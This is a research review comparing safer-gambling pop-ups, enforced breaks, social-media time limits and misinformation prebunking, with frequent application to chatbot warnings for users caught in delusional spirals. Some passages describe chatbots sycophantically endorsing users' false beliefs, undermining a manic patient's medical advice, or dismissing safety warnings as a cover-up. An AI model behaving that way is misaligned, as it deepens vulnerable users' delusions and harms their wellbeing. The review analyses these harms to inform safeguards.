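Researchers distinguish messages that inform players from self-appraisal messages, which ask players to judge their own behaviour. *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions* (Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in a randomised trial at a hospital in Nantes, France. The analysis covered 58 online gamblers, who played on their favourite site with their own accounts and money. Four pop-ups interrupted each session. One group saw information, such as "All gambling games are part chance", another saw questions,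 such as "Have you spent more money than you intended?", and a third saw blank pop-ups.

The questions were more memorable, with 77% of the self-appraisal group correctly recalling at least one message, compared with 35% of the informative group. But neither type significantly changed how much money people wagered during the session or by the follow-up 15 days later. Sports and horse-racing bettors who had seen the questions were spending less time gambling by then. The trial had so few people that it could have missed modest benefits, and it measured so many outcomes that this one positive result could be due to chance.

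Of the people who saw messages with text, 83% said the pop-ups had little or no effect on their gambling. More than half found them disturbing, and some associated them with adverts. Both proportions were higher among players at risk of gambling problems, the group the messages were supposed to help.

Auer and Griffiths (2015) ran a larger study with the operator of a live German-language slot-machine site, reported in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*. The operator's pop-up told players that they had played 1,000 games and asked whether they wanted to continue. The researchers wrote a longer version, adding that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning does not increase during a session, and that a break often helps.

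In the three months before the change, 75 of the 11,232 sessions that reached 1,000 games ended at the pop-up (0.7%), compared with 169 of 11,878 in the three months after (1.4%). The longer message ended about one extra session for every 130 that reached it. Of the 139 players who stopped at the new message, 98 continued past it at least one other time.

Auer and Griffiths argue that even a small effect is worthwhile alongside other protections. But they compared two periods instead of assigning players at random, so something else that changed between the periods might explain the effect. They also added several kinds of content at once, so the benefit could have come from the comparison with other players, the fact about odds, the advice or the extra length.

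The most recent large trial, *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial* (Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues, 2025), measured intentions. Researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to public policy, showed a mock gambling site to 4,532 British adults who gamble. One group saw no message, and a second saw an informative message from a real operator. A third saw a new message that used a rollercoaster analogy to present safer-gambling tools as normal for everyone. The fourth saw a version of the new message that also prompted them to reflect on their own gambling.

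Participants then rated how likely they were to take steps in the next three months, such as setting a spending limit. The average likelihood was 21.1% without a message and 24.5% with the new one. Adding the reflection prompt did not raise it significantly further, and the new messages did no better overall than the operator's existing one. But the prompt did lead more people to click for information about safer-gambling tools and other options.

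The increase in intentions came mainly from people who were not at risk. Among people with any sign of gambling problems, the average was 32.7% without a message, 32.4% with the new message and 35.4% with the reflection prompt, and none of these differences was significant. Bokobza and colleagues treat stated intentions as an upper limit on what people would do.

Asking players to reflect can also have unwanted effects. In *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024) describe a laboratory study in which self-appraisal messages slowed betting during losing streaks but increased the average stake during both winning and losing streaks. Researchers who measured only speed would have counted the messages as a partial success.

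### Why laboratory results look better

Players are more likely to notice a message in a laboratory than on a live site. Even on the Behavioural Insights Team's mock site, which had none of the promotions that fill real gambling sites, only 42% to 55% of people in the message groups remembered seeing anything about safer gambling. The Danish researchers could not survey players on the live sites, so they do not know how many read the messages. Evans (2026), in *GC study participants call for more empathetic retail staff*, reports that bettors in a British study preferred to play without disruptive interventions, while casino players wanted support as they played.

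Laboratory participants have also volunteered, and they know researchers are interested in how they gamble. In many experiments they play for credits or small prizes and have little of their own to lose. *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions* describes a plan for a trial in a replica bar, in which researchers lead 80 people to believe they are risking their own money so that the stakes feel more real.

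Tests of safer-gambling messages are more convincing when participants bet real money. In Newall, Hayes and colleagues' *Evaluation of the “take time to think” safer gambling message*, participants earned £5 for a short typing task and could keep the money or bet it on online roulette. The slogan in the title had recently become the British industry's main safer-gambling message. One group did not see it, another saw it on screen throughout, and a third also had to close a pop-up containing it before they could play.

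Among the 2,278 people in the analysis, neither version clearly changed the share of money bet, the speed of play, the number of spins or interest in a support service. The trial had about a 79% chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points in the share bet, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Newall (2020) reported three experiments on the previous slogan, "When the fun stops, stop". None showed a reduction in gambling, and in one, people who saw the slogan bet a larger share of their money.

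These generic slogans also failed in experiments, so the setting alone cannot explain the difference between laboratory and live results. Much of the pooled laboratory effect came from messages about a player's own spending or limits. But personal information is not enough by itself, since the Danish activity pop-ups showed players exactly how much they had lost. Reminders of a limit may work better because players set the limit before they became absorbed in the game.

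Laboratory researchers also often measure the speed of play or whether someone stops at a limit that day, whereas the Danish researchers measured the amount bet over several weeks. A player who slows down for ten minutes but bets more the next evening to make up for it would show an improvement on the laboratory measures but not on the Danish one.

Publication bias may also have inflated the averages, if researchers or journals were less willing to publish failures. Bjørseth and colleagues checked for this by looking at whether the spread of results was lopsided. The results suggested that studies with larger effects were missing, and adjusting for this raised the averages to 0.578 for cognition and 0.616 for behaviour. This is only mildly reassuring, because such checks are unreliable when results vary so much. Seven other papers reported too little data to be included, and it is unclear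 how they would have changed the averages.

Operators also have a conflict of interest. Riley and colleagues question whether companies that profit from gambling are suited to running measures meant to reduce it. In the Danish experiments, the operators' own designers produced the final messages, though the authority approved them. A chatbot company that designs and tests its own warnings has a similar conflict, particularly if a successful warning would make people use the product less.

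### Correcting beliefs about the odds

If false beliefs about chance drive people to gamble, correcting those beliefs should reduce their gambling. Arshad, Lakew and colleagues (2026), in *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players*, tested this with 18,981 new customers of Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. The company randomly assigned customers on their third day of play to a 49-second video, a three-question quiz on the same facts, or neither. One quiz question was whether losing several times in a row makes a win more likely next time.

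When players could skip the lesson, only 7.1% finished the video and 23.6% finished the quiz. When they had to complete it before playing, at least 98% did. But over the next 12 weeks, no group differed significantly from customers who received no lesson, either in how much they gambled or in their use of tools such as spending limits.

Lack of exposure cannot explain the result for the more than 5,000 people who completed a compulsory lesson. However, Arshad and colleagues compared gambling records, not beliefs, so they cannot tell whether the lesson failed to correct players' beliefs or corrected them without affecting their betting. New customers may also have had less of a habit to change than people who had gambled for years.

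Fifteen days after the session in the Nantes trial, at-risk players who had seen the informative messages scored 1.9 points lower than before on an illusion-of-control scale, while those who had seen blank pop-ups scored 2.7 points higher. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they wagered. The difference in scores is weak evidence that the messages corrected a belief. Only 16 people received the informative messages, not all of them were at risk, and more than half of the gap came from an unexplained rise in the comparison group.

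Other studies have found that players can become better informed without gambling less. Riley and colleagues describe an experiment in which a quiz helped players estimate their spending more accurately but did not reduce it. Arshad and colleagues cite research in which information centres in casinos corrected misconceptions about randomness but did not change gambling behaviour. But they also cite a field study in which a banner about randomness on gambling terminals reduced both false beliefs and gambling. A better understanding of chance may help some players, but researchers cannot assume it will.

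One reason is that misunderstanding the odds is only part of why people gamble. In Nantes, 61% of participants said that fun was one of their main motives, and learning that a game is random does not make it less fun. Chatbot users may likewise keep talking for company after they stop believing they have made a discovery. But some of the most dangerous actions in a spiral, such as confronting a supposed persecutor, make little sense without the belief, so correcting it may do more to prevent them than correcting beliefs about odds does to prevent gambling.

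Teaching people about the seller's methods may be more effective than teaching them about chance. In Torrance, Russell and colleagues' *The effect of a brief intervention video on gambling advertising resistance*, young adults became more sceptical of gambling adverts after watching a video on the tactics used in them. They also reported responding to fewer promotions over the next month. A behaviour warning for a chatbot takes a similar approach. The gambling results were self-reported, however, and responding to fewer promotions does not necessarily mean betting less.

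### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

After a gambling pop-up appears, the machine's odds stay the same and it cannot dispute the warning. But a user who sees a warning in a chatbot can ask the chatbot what it means, and a sycophantic chatbot may reply that the warning is only a formality, or that it proves the company is trying to hide the user's discovery. ChatGPT undermined doctors' advice to a manic patient in much the same way. Tests of chatbot warnings therefore need to include the conversation that follows the warning, a factor gambling researchers have never had to consider.

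On the other hand, a chatbot can tailor an intervention to the conversation. A gambling site can display a player's losses, but it cannot ask why the player expects to win them back and respond to the answer. The chatbots that reduced belief in conspiracy theories asked people why they held their beliefs and responded to the reasons they gave. The disappointing results for pop-ups are therefore weak evidence about whether a well-argued reality-check prompt would work. They are more informative about AI-identity labels and break reminders, which are brief and identical for everyone.

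The false beliefs are different too. Gamblers tend to make the same few mistakes about chance, so one short text can correct them all, and every loss is further evidence against them. A generic message is unlikely to address a private belief that a chatbot keeps endorsing, because the belief is particular to one person and the user doesn't regularly see evidence against it.

Gambling researchers can measure the harm they want to prevent fairly directly, because losses appear in the operator's records. A chatbot company can see that a user closed the app after a break reminder, but not whether the user is still certain, for example, that strangers are following them. If the company judged its messages only by time spent in the app, it could count a message as a success even if the user left more convinced.

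## Breaks, time limits and delays in gambling and social media

Gambling operators and social media companies have tried enforced breaks, break reminders, daily limits and short delays. Reminders that people can dismiss have had little measurable effect. Enforced breaks keep people away, but the effect mostly disappears soon after they end. Hardly any of this research measured beliefs, and no published study appears to have measured the effects of break reminders in chatbots.

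### Three ways a pause could help

A session break could slow a delusional spiral because the chatbot cannot endorse a belief while the user is away. It could also give the user time to calm down or to ask someone else about the belief. In the Bayesian model, only asking someone else would lower the user's confidence in the belief, since a pause alone adds no evidence.

| What the pause does | What researchers would find if it worked this way |
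|---|---|
| Ends exposure | Total use falls over the following days, and confidence in the belief stops rising while the user is away |
| Lets the user calm down | The user returns calmer and less sure of the belief, even without having learned anything new |
| Gives time to consult someone | More users talk to another person, and confidence falls further when the break comes with a suggestion to do so |

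### Whether a pause makes people want to continue

Some psychologists expect enforced breaks to backfire. They think interrupting a habitual activity creates an unpleasant tension that drives people to finish what they started. *Breaks in Play* (Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 141 university students who played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes. The two highest scorers would win $40 each. One group then answered a short questionnaire and went straight back to the game. The others first had to read about Leonardo da Vinci for three or eight minutes.

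The breaks increased craving. On a scale from 0 to 100, students rated their urge to continue at an average of 30.1 after the three-minute break and 38.8 after the eight-minute one, both significantly higher than in the group without a break. Irritation with the interruption statistically accounted for about 60% of the effect. This is plausible because the students were competing for a prize and had to stop to read an encyclopaedia article.

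After another 15 minutes of blackjack, the three groups no longer differed significantly in how much they wanted to keep playing. Blaszczynski and colleagues argue that the craving persisted, because students who reported more craving during the break also had a stronger desire to keep playing at the end. But students who enjoyed blackjack more would have scored higher both times anyway.

The breaks also made no difference to how absorbed the students said they had been. However, the questions were about the blackjack session, so a break that came afterwards had little chance of changing the answers. In another laboratory study, described by Riley and colleagues, a three-minute break did slow betting during long losing runs among 74 people who regularly gambled on machines.

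### Enforced breaks on real gambling accounts

Norsk Tipping, the Norwegian gambling company, already required online customers to take a 90-second break after an hour of continuous play. In *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 21,129 customers to this break or a modified version for five weeks. The usual break displayed a pop-up with a notice that the customer had been playing for an hour, a countdown and a link to the company's responsible-gambling site. The modified versions added a logout button, and some lasted five or 15 minutes. Players could not avoid the break by opening another session.

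The table shows how long players waited after the break ended before gambling again, and how the amount they bet in their first hour back compared with the hour before the break.

| Break | Median extra wait | Longest-waiting quarter | Median change in amount bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds, usual version | 0.5 minutes | 2.2 minutes or more | −20.4% |
| 90 seconds with logout button | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes or more | −19.2% |
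| 5 minutes with logout button | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes or more | −19.1% |
| 15 minutes with logout button | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes or more | −17.3% |

The 15-minute break kept players away for longer than it lasted, and after a quarter of these breaks, they stayed away for at least another 40 minutes. But there is little sign that players came back calmer. Betting fell by about a fifth whatever the length of the break, probably because the breaks interrupted unusually heavy sessions and betting in the next hour tends to be closer to normal. There is also no sign that waiting increased craving, since players who waited longer did not bet significantly more when they returned.

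Every player in the trial had a break of at least 90 seconds, so the trial could not compare a break with no break. Adding the player's bets, winnings and losses for the day to the pop-up made no significant difference to how soon players returned.

In *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023), the same team followed customers for longer. Before the trial, the half of players who returned fastest typically resumed about ten seconds after the 90-second break ended. After a 15-minute break, they waited almost 20 times as long, but this was still only about three minutes. Players were more likely to log out during longer breaks, and those who logged out generally stayed away the longest.

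Most of the effect disappeared when the company went back to 90-second breaks for everyone. Only players who had had more than nine of the 15-minute breaks still waited significantly longer to return than before, by 60% to 66%, or about 17 seconds for someone who used to return after ten. About 97% of players in every group were still gambling on the site after the trial, so the longer breaks did not drive customers away.

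A much longer break had a larger effect on same-day gambling. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) examined an online casino operator that began blocking British customers for an hour after their tenth deposit in a day. Among customers who reached ten deposits, the share who made another that day fell from 73% to 32%, and the share who placed another bet fell from 99.9% to 55%.

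These figures probably exaggerate how many players decided to stop. Anyone who made a tenth deposit after 11 p.m. could not play again before midnight, so they counted as having stopped for the day. The study also compared two periods instead of assigning customers at random, and it could not detect customers who spent the hour on another company's site.

The next day, 71% of customers placed a bet, up from 66% before the change, while the share making a deposit hardly changed. Auer and Griffiths suggest that the break may have made customers more inclined to bet. A simpler explanation is that the break left some customers with an unspent deposit, which they then bet the next day. Late-night players may also have resumed after midnight. Deposits, bets and time spent playing did not change significantly over the next few weeks.

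An earlier study, Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths (2019), *The Effects of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling*, examined 90-second breaks on Norwegian gambling terminals. People who had a break spent more over the next 24 hours than the comparison group. But the comparison group had chosen to stop just before the hour was up, so they may have been less keen gamblers to begin with. According to *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, most studies of safer-gambling tools that use operators' records come from Auer, Griffiths and their collaborators, so it would be useful for other teams to repeat the work.

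The most relevant result for delusional spirals comes from a randomised trial that Riley and colleagues describe, in which at-risk online gamblers excluded themselves from gambling sites for seven days and could not shorten the period. Their gambling did not change in the short term, but their cravings and distorted beliefs about gambling decreased. This suggests that some false beliefs can weaken when people spend time away from the activity that sustains them. The result fits the model in which beliefs fade without reinforcement better than it fits the Bayesian model, although the gamblers may also have talked to someone or reflected on their losses during the week. It also may not apply to delusional spirals, because mistaken ideas about luck are less personal than a belief that one has been chosen for a mission.

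### Break reminders and daily limits on social media

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18. After an hour, they can continue by entering a passcode, which KEYT describes as a way of making them actively decide to stay.

TikTok's own experiment found that the prompts reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, a fall of 1.4%. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports these figures from internal documents that were quoted in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky and became public by accident. The complaint alleges that TikTok judged the feature's success partly by public trust gained through media coverage, not by reduced screen time, and planned to "revisit the design" if it cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. TikTok replied that the complaint used misleading quotations and took outdated documents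 out of context.

Instagram's Take a Break feature suggests a ten-minute pause when a session passes a set length. At first, teenagers had to switch it on themselves. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's wellbeing team in 2022 and early 2023, testified in August 2026 that about 0.2% of teenage users did so. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports that Instagram considered turning the reminders on for everyone but decided against it because it expected its main business measures to suffer. According to SBS, internal documents shown at the same trial put adoption at 1.8%, compared with 8.7% for a feature that silences notifications at night. Both estimates for Take a Break are low, and they may differ because they come from different dates or ways of counting.

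In 2021, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, publicly described the early results as promising because more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. That could be true even if almost no teenagers set them, so a company can make a safeguard look successful by counting only the people who chose it.

Instagram's Take a Break reminders have been on by default in teenagers' accounts since 2024 (Fortune, 2026). Meta, which owns Instagram, says that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 keep the default restrictions, but this figure doesn't measure how many stop scrolling when a reminder appears. Mosseri told the court that the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped" (Michigan Public, 2026).

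### Self-chosen limits and short delays

People who set their own limits use their phones less. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song randomly gave some of about 2,000 Android users a tool for setting daily limits on individual apps. Over 12 weeks, it reduced their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by about 16%, or 22 minutes a day, a much larger reduction than TikTok found with its default prompt. But the participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and many probably wanted to cut down.

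Few people seek out such tools. Riley and colleagues cite an analysis of almost 50,000 online gamblers in which only 1.3% set a spending limit. In a study of around 25,000 customers of Australian betting sites, a message encouraging them to set a deposit limit raised the share who did so from 0.08% to 0.71%.

A short delay before an app opens can lead people to give up on opening it. The phone app "one sec" makes people wait a few seconds when they try to open an app they have chosen to restrict, then asks whether they still want to open it. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) analysed six weeks of data from 280 users. The users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open a restricted app, and by the end they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. This field study had no comparison group, and its participants had installed the tool themselves. In a separate experiment, offering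 people an easy way to back out had the largest effect, while a message asking them to think about their choice had no clear effect.

The Norwegian gambling trial supports the same conclusion. Players took 24% longer to return when the 90-second break included a logout button, although the difference was only a few seconds for most of them. ChatGPT's break reminder has two buttons, but neither ends the conversation.

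Slowing an activity down can reduce harm without reducing time spent on it. Riley and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,002 online gamblers in which people bet less money on a slower roulette game, even though they played for longer. A chatbot that replied more slowly might give users more time to think, but also more time to look forward to its next endorsement.

The closest test with chatbots concerns writing. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six ways of making each exchange more demanding, such as requiring users to contribute something themselves or restricting access to the generated text. All six made the task longer and harder for the 24 participants, but also made the writing feel more their own. Effects on what they remembered were less consistent, and the same obstacle could help or hinder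 people depending on their goals. The study does not show whether users would become more critical of a chatbot that agreed with them.

Other prompts interrupt people just before they do something they may regret. Twitter tested a prompt that asked users to reconsider a reply its software had identified as potentially offensive. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022) reported that users deleted 9% of the tweets that triggered the prompt and revised another 22%. People in the group eligible for prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the comparison group. This overall reduction was smaller partly because the software missed some offensive tweets and most people who saw the prompt posted anyway.

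A chatbot could use a similar prompt when a user asks for help with a letter accusing a neighbour of spying, or with a warning to a government agency. It could suggest waiting until morning and showing the draft to someone first. This might prevent a harmful act even if the user remained convinced, but Twitter's results suggest that most people would send the message anyway.

### Effects of longer breaks on wellbeing

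Using an app less does not necessarily make people feel much better. Before the 2020 US election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid more than 35,000 people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for either one week or six weeks. Those who stopped for six weeks scored slightly better on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who stopped for one, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

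A similar trial tested a break from chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84.4% said they used it mainly for productivity.

*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that used a browser extension rather than reminders to enforce breaks. The extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. People in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying away. About 81% of them stayed away without a violation, compared with 92% of the one-day group.

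Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Judging by the reported p-value, the 95% interval is roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the effect could be negligible. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.30. They also departed from their planned analysis, although the original method gave similar estimates. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. People in the two-week group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

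Participants wrote that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. This is some evidence that a long break can lead people to consult someone else. However, asking a colleague to check an email is easier than asking whether strangers are really following you. Zhao and colleagues studied loneliness and social contact, so the trial cannot show what happens to a false belief. The break was also long, paid and closely monitored, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a pop-up that users can dismiss with one click.

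### How breaks from chatbots differ

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many users stop when they see a ChatGPT break reminder, or how soon they return, and there seems to be no outside study of the reminders. In July 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Reflect. *Claude Reflect is here* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes it as a dashboard that tracks people's AI habits and includes a question about whether they want to cut back. Users can schedule break reminders and quiet hours, and can turn both off, according to *Дзеркало звичок* (InternetUA, 2026). No results seem to be available for these features.

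ChatGPT's reminder at least reaches people who have not asked for it, unlike the early version of Take a Break. Claude's optional reminders will probably appeal most to people who already worry about overusing it. Someone who believes they are about to save the world has little reason to schedule a break.

Enforcing breaks would solve the problem of uptake but might not reduce use by much. If chatbot users responded like the typical player in the Norwegian trial, a 15-minute break after every hour would keep them away for about 21.5 minutes each time, reducing the time they could spend chatting by about a quarter. Allan Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT came to more than ten hours a day, so a quarter less would still have left him with more than seven. A break that covered the night would have been more likely to protect his sleep than short pauses during the day.

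A locked-out user could also open a different chatbot. This might help correct a false belief if the new chatbot judged the claim independently, without seeing the earlier conversation, but the user could paste in the old messages. An enforced break might also provoke the irritation that Blaszczynski and colleagues found, or convince a suspicious user that the company was trying to suppress a discovery.

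What happens after a break matters more for chatbots than for gambling because a chatbot, unlike a slot machine, can continue a story about the user's life from where it stopped. It can draw on the open conversation or its memory of earlier chats, so a user who returned calmer and less certain could quickly become convinced again. Claude Reflect is available only to users who have memory switched on, so its break reminders go to people whose next conversation can draw on previous ones.

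After a break, a company could start the user in a new conversation without the old messages or memories. It could also use the break to suggest showing the idea to a particular person. Nobody appears to have tested either combination. Users who rely on the chatbot for long projects would have good reason to object to losing their history.

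## Prebunking, accuracy prompts and fact-check labels against misinformation

Prebunking aims to teach people to recognise a misleading claim or technique before they meet it, whereas a break can only interrupt a belief that has already started to grow. Misinformation researchers have tested prebunking on tens of thousands of people. They have also tested accuracy prompts, which ask people to consider whether a claim is true, and labels on claims that fact-checkers have found false.

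Fact-check labels have the clearest effect on belief. Prebunking helps people recognise the tricks they have just learned about, but researchers disagree about whether it makes people better at telling true claims from false ones or only more suspicious.

### How inoculation works

Most prebunking draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes an inoculation as a warning that someone may try to mislead you, followed by a weakened example of the attempt and its refutation. One Instagram video warned viewers about fearmongering and showed them an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". Hardly anyone would believe the headline, but it uses fear in the same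 way as more convincing ones.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, distinguishes two kinds of inoculation. Issue-based inoculation refutes a particular claim in advance, such as the claim that scientists disagree about climate change. Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognize a misleading tactic, such as scapegoating. Issue-based inoculation requires knowing the false claim beforehand, so it cannot cover a belief that a user has not yet invented. Technique-based inoculation can cover new claims, but only if people spot the tactic in unfamiliar material.

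### Games, videos and the transfer problem

In six experiments with 6,464 Americans, Roozenbeek and colleagues showed some participants a 90-second video about one of five misinformation techniques, including emotionally manipulative language and false dichotomies. The others watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts, some of which used the technique while others made a similar point neutrally.

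The videos made people better at recognising which posts used the technique (d = 0.28 to 0.68). They had less effect on people's ability to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (d = 0.10 to 0.44) and on which posts people said they would share (d = 0.10 to 0.34).

The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube adverts. Within a day of watching, some viewers saw a headline and were asked which manipulation technique it used. Across 22,632 answers, viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than similar people who had not seen a video. The standardised difference was 0.09, just below the 0.10 the team had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Every headline contained a manipulation technique, so a viewer who had started seeing manipulation everywhere could have scored as well as one who had learned to recognise it.

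Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, reported a much larger gain from the 19-second yoga video. In a one-question quiz on Instagram, 59.6% of British users who had watched it identified emotional manipulation in a headline, compared with 38.2% of the control group. Five months later the gap was still about 22 percentage points.

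These figures are less impressive than they look. Instagram's advertising system did not allow proper randomisation, the treatment group included only people who had watched at least half the video, and about 1% of the users invited to take the quiz answered it. The control group also scored below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options, so something about this headline may have misled them.

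Unlike a quiz, social media does not tell people to look for manipulation. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed with either Roozenbeek and colleagues' emotional-language video or an unrelated one partway through. The inoculation video reduced sharing of manipulative posts in only one of four experiments (d = 0.16), in which the feed consisted entirely of posts that researchers had written to test emotional language. When the feed contained real tweets, or invented posts that also used other techniques, the video had no reliable effect on sharing. Chatbot users would have a harder task, because they would have to notice flattery in replies that also contain useful help.

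### How quickly the effects fade

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed people for about a month in experiments with 11,759 participants. One experiment tested a text about the scientific consensus on climate change. Among people who read a misleading petition, those who had not read the text lowered their estimate of how many scientists agree by 4.8 points, while those who had read it first raised theirs by 7.3 points.

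The table shows the standardised effects of three kinds of inoculation. Some participants also received a booster after eight or nine days. The experiments measured different outcomes, so the figures are best compared within each row.

| Inoculation | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
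| Game about six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about one technique | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The effects of the text and the game shrank most in the first days, as memories do. How well people remembered the lesson predicted its lasting effect better than how motivated they were to resist misinformation. The results for the video boosters also suggest that memory matters more than motivation. A second video that repeated how to spot manipulative language gave the effect of 0.44, while one that only repeated the warning about misinformation gave 0.26, little more than no booster. The confidence intervals for these effects overlap, so the advantage of the first booster is uncertain. People who received a booster for the text did not do significantly better than those who had read it once.

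### More discerning or only more distrustful?

Suppose people believe 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones before an intervention. The table shows two possible results.

| | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Result A | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Result B | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

In result A, people became more distrustful but no more discerning, while in result B they became more discerning. A researcher who reported only that false beliefs fell from 40% to 30% would describe both results identically.

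Subtracting the percentage of false claims believed from the percentage of true claims believed can also mislead, because the result mixes the ability to tell them apart with a general tendency to believe or doubt (Altay and Pfänder, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*). Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that a person believes a claim if it seems plausible enough to pass some threshold. If plausibility follows a bell curve, raising the threshold could reduce belief in true claims from 90% to about 80% and in false claims from 40% to 25%. The gap would grow from 50 points to about 55, although the person would be no better at telling true claims from false ones.

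Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?*, applied this method to existing studies of two inoculation games, Bad News and Go Viral!. When the true and false news items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart, but led them to judge more of both kinds to be false. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a study by Hoes and colleagues that collected new data and also found that people became more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false.

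Inoculation researchers replied with a larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos consistently helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall.

Stafford finds this persuasive but notes that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies shared a flaw, such as unrealistic test items, analysing 33 of them together would not remove it. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a separate analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, supported the critics' view. It found that inoculation and media-literacy training made people more likely to judge information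 false but no better at telling true information from false. Paying people for correct answers did improve this ability.

An earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, appeared to favour inoculation. Inoculated people considered misinformation less credible (d = −0.36) and true information more credible (d = 0.20), but were not significantly less willing to share misinformation. However, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised serious concerns about its methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) have since clarified in *Correction* how they conducted the meta-analysis, including that they accepted studies without full randomisation. The meta-analysis therefore cannot settle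 the dispute.

Both sides could be right if they are measuring different skills. Roozenbeek and colleagues' experiments compared manipulative posts, which were not necessarily false, with neutral counterparts. A lesson about emotional language should help people tell these apart, but it would help much less with real news, where tone doesn't reliably indicate whether a report is true.

A better lesson might warn people against overusing it. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, identified 13 groups of persuasion strategies in more than 200,000 fact-checked claims. They taught people these strategies and reminded them that a claim can use one and still be true. In a randomised trial, 749 Americans received the full briefing, one of its two parts, an accuracy prompt or nothing. They then rated how believable they found 20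 claims on a scale from 1 to 7.

Discernment was 0.23 points higher with the full briefing than with no briefing (d = 0.15), but the difference was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) on topics that participants said were unfamiliar and 0.04 on familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, so the briefing did not appear to make people cynical.

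The reminder may have contributed to this, although the trial did not detect a difference in people. When Guo and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash the same lesson without the reminder, it rated true claims as less credible and its discernment halved. Guo and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in people by Pennycook and colleagues, in which inoculation against emotional language improved discernment only when combined with an accuracy prompt.

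### Accuracy prompts and fact-check labels

Accuracy prompts are based on the idea that people often know enough to doubt a claim but don't stop to consider whether it is true. The prompts seem to affect sharing more than belief. Roozenbeek and colleagues describe an experiment in which they led Twitter users to share more links from high-quality news sources. In Guo and colleagues' trial, however, a prompt did not detectably change how well people told true claims from false ones, and the analysis of 30 experiments found no significant effect on either this ability or general scepticism. This makes sense, because the prompts give people no new information. They may stop someone from posting a doubtful story without thinking, but a person who has already considered whether it is true and reached the wrong answer will probably reach it again.

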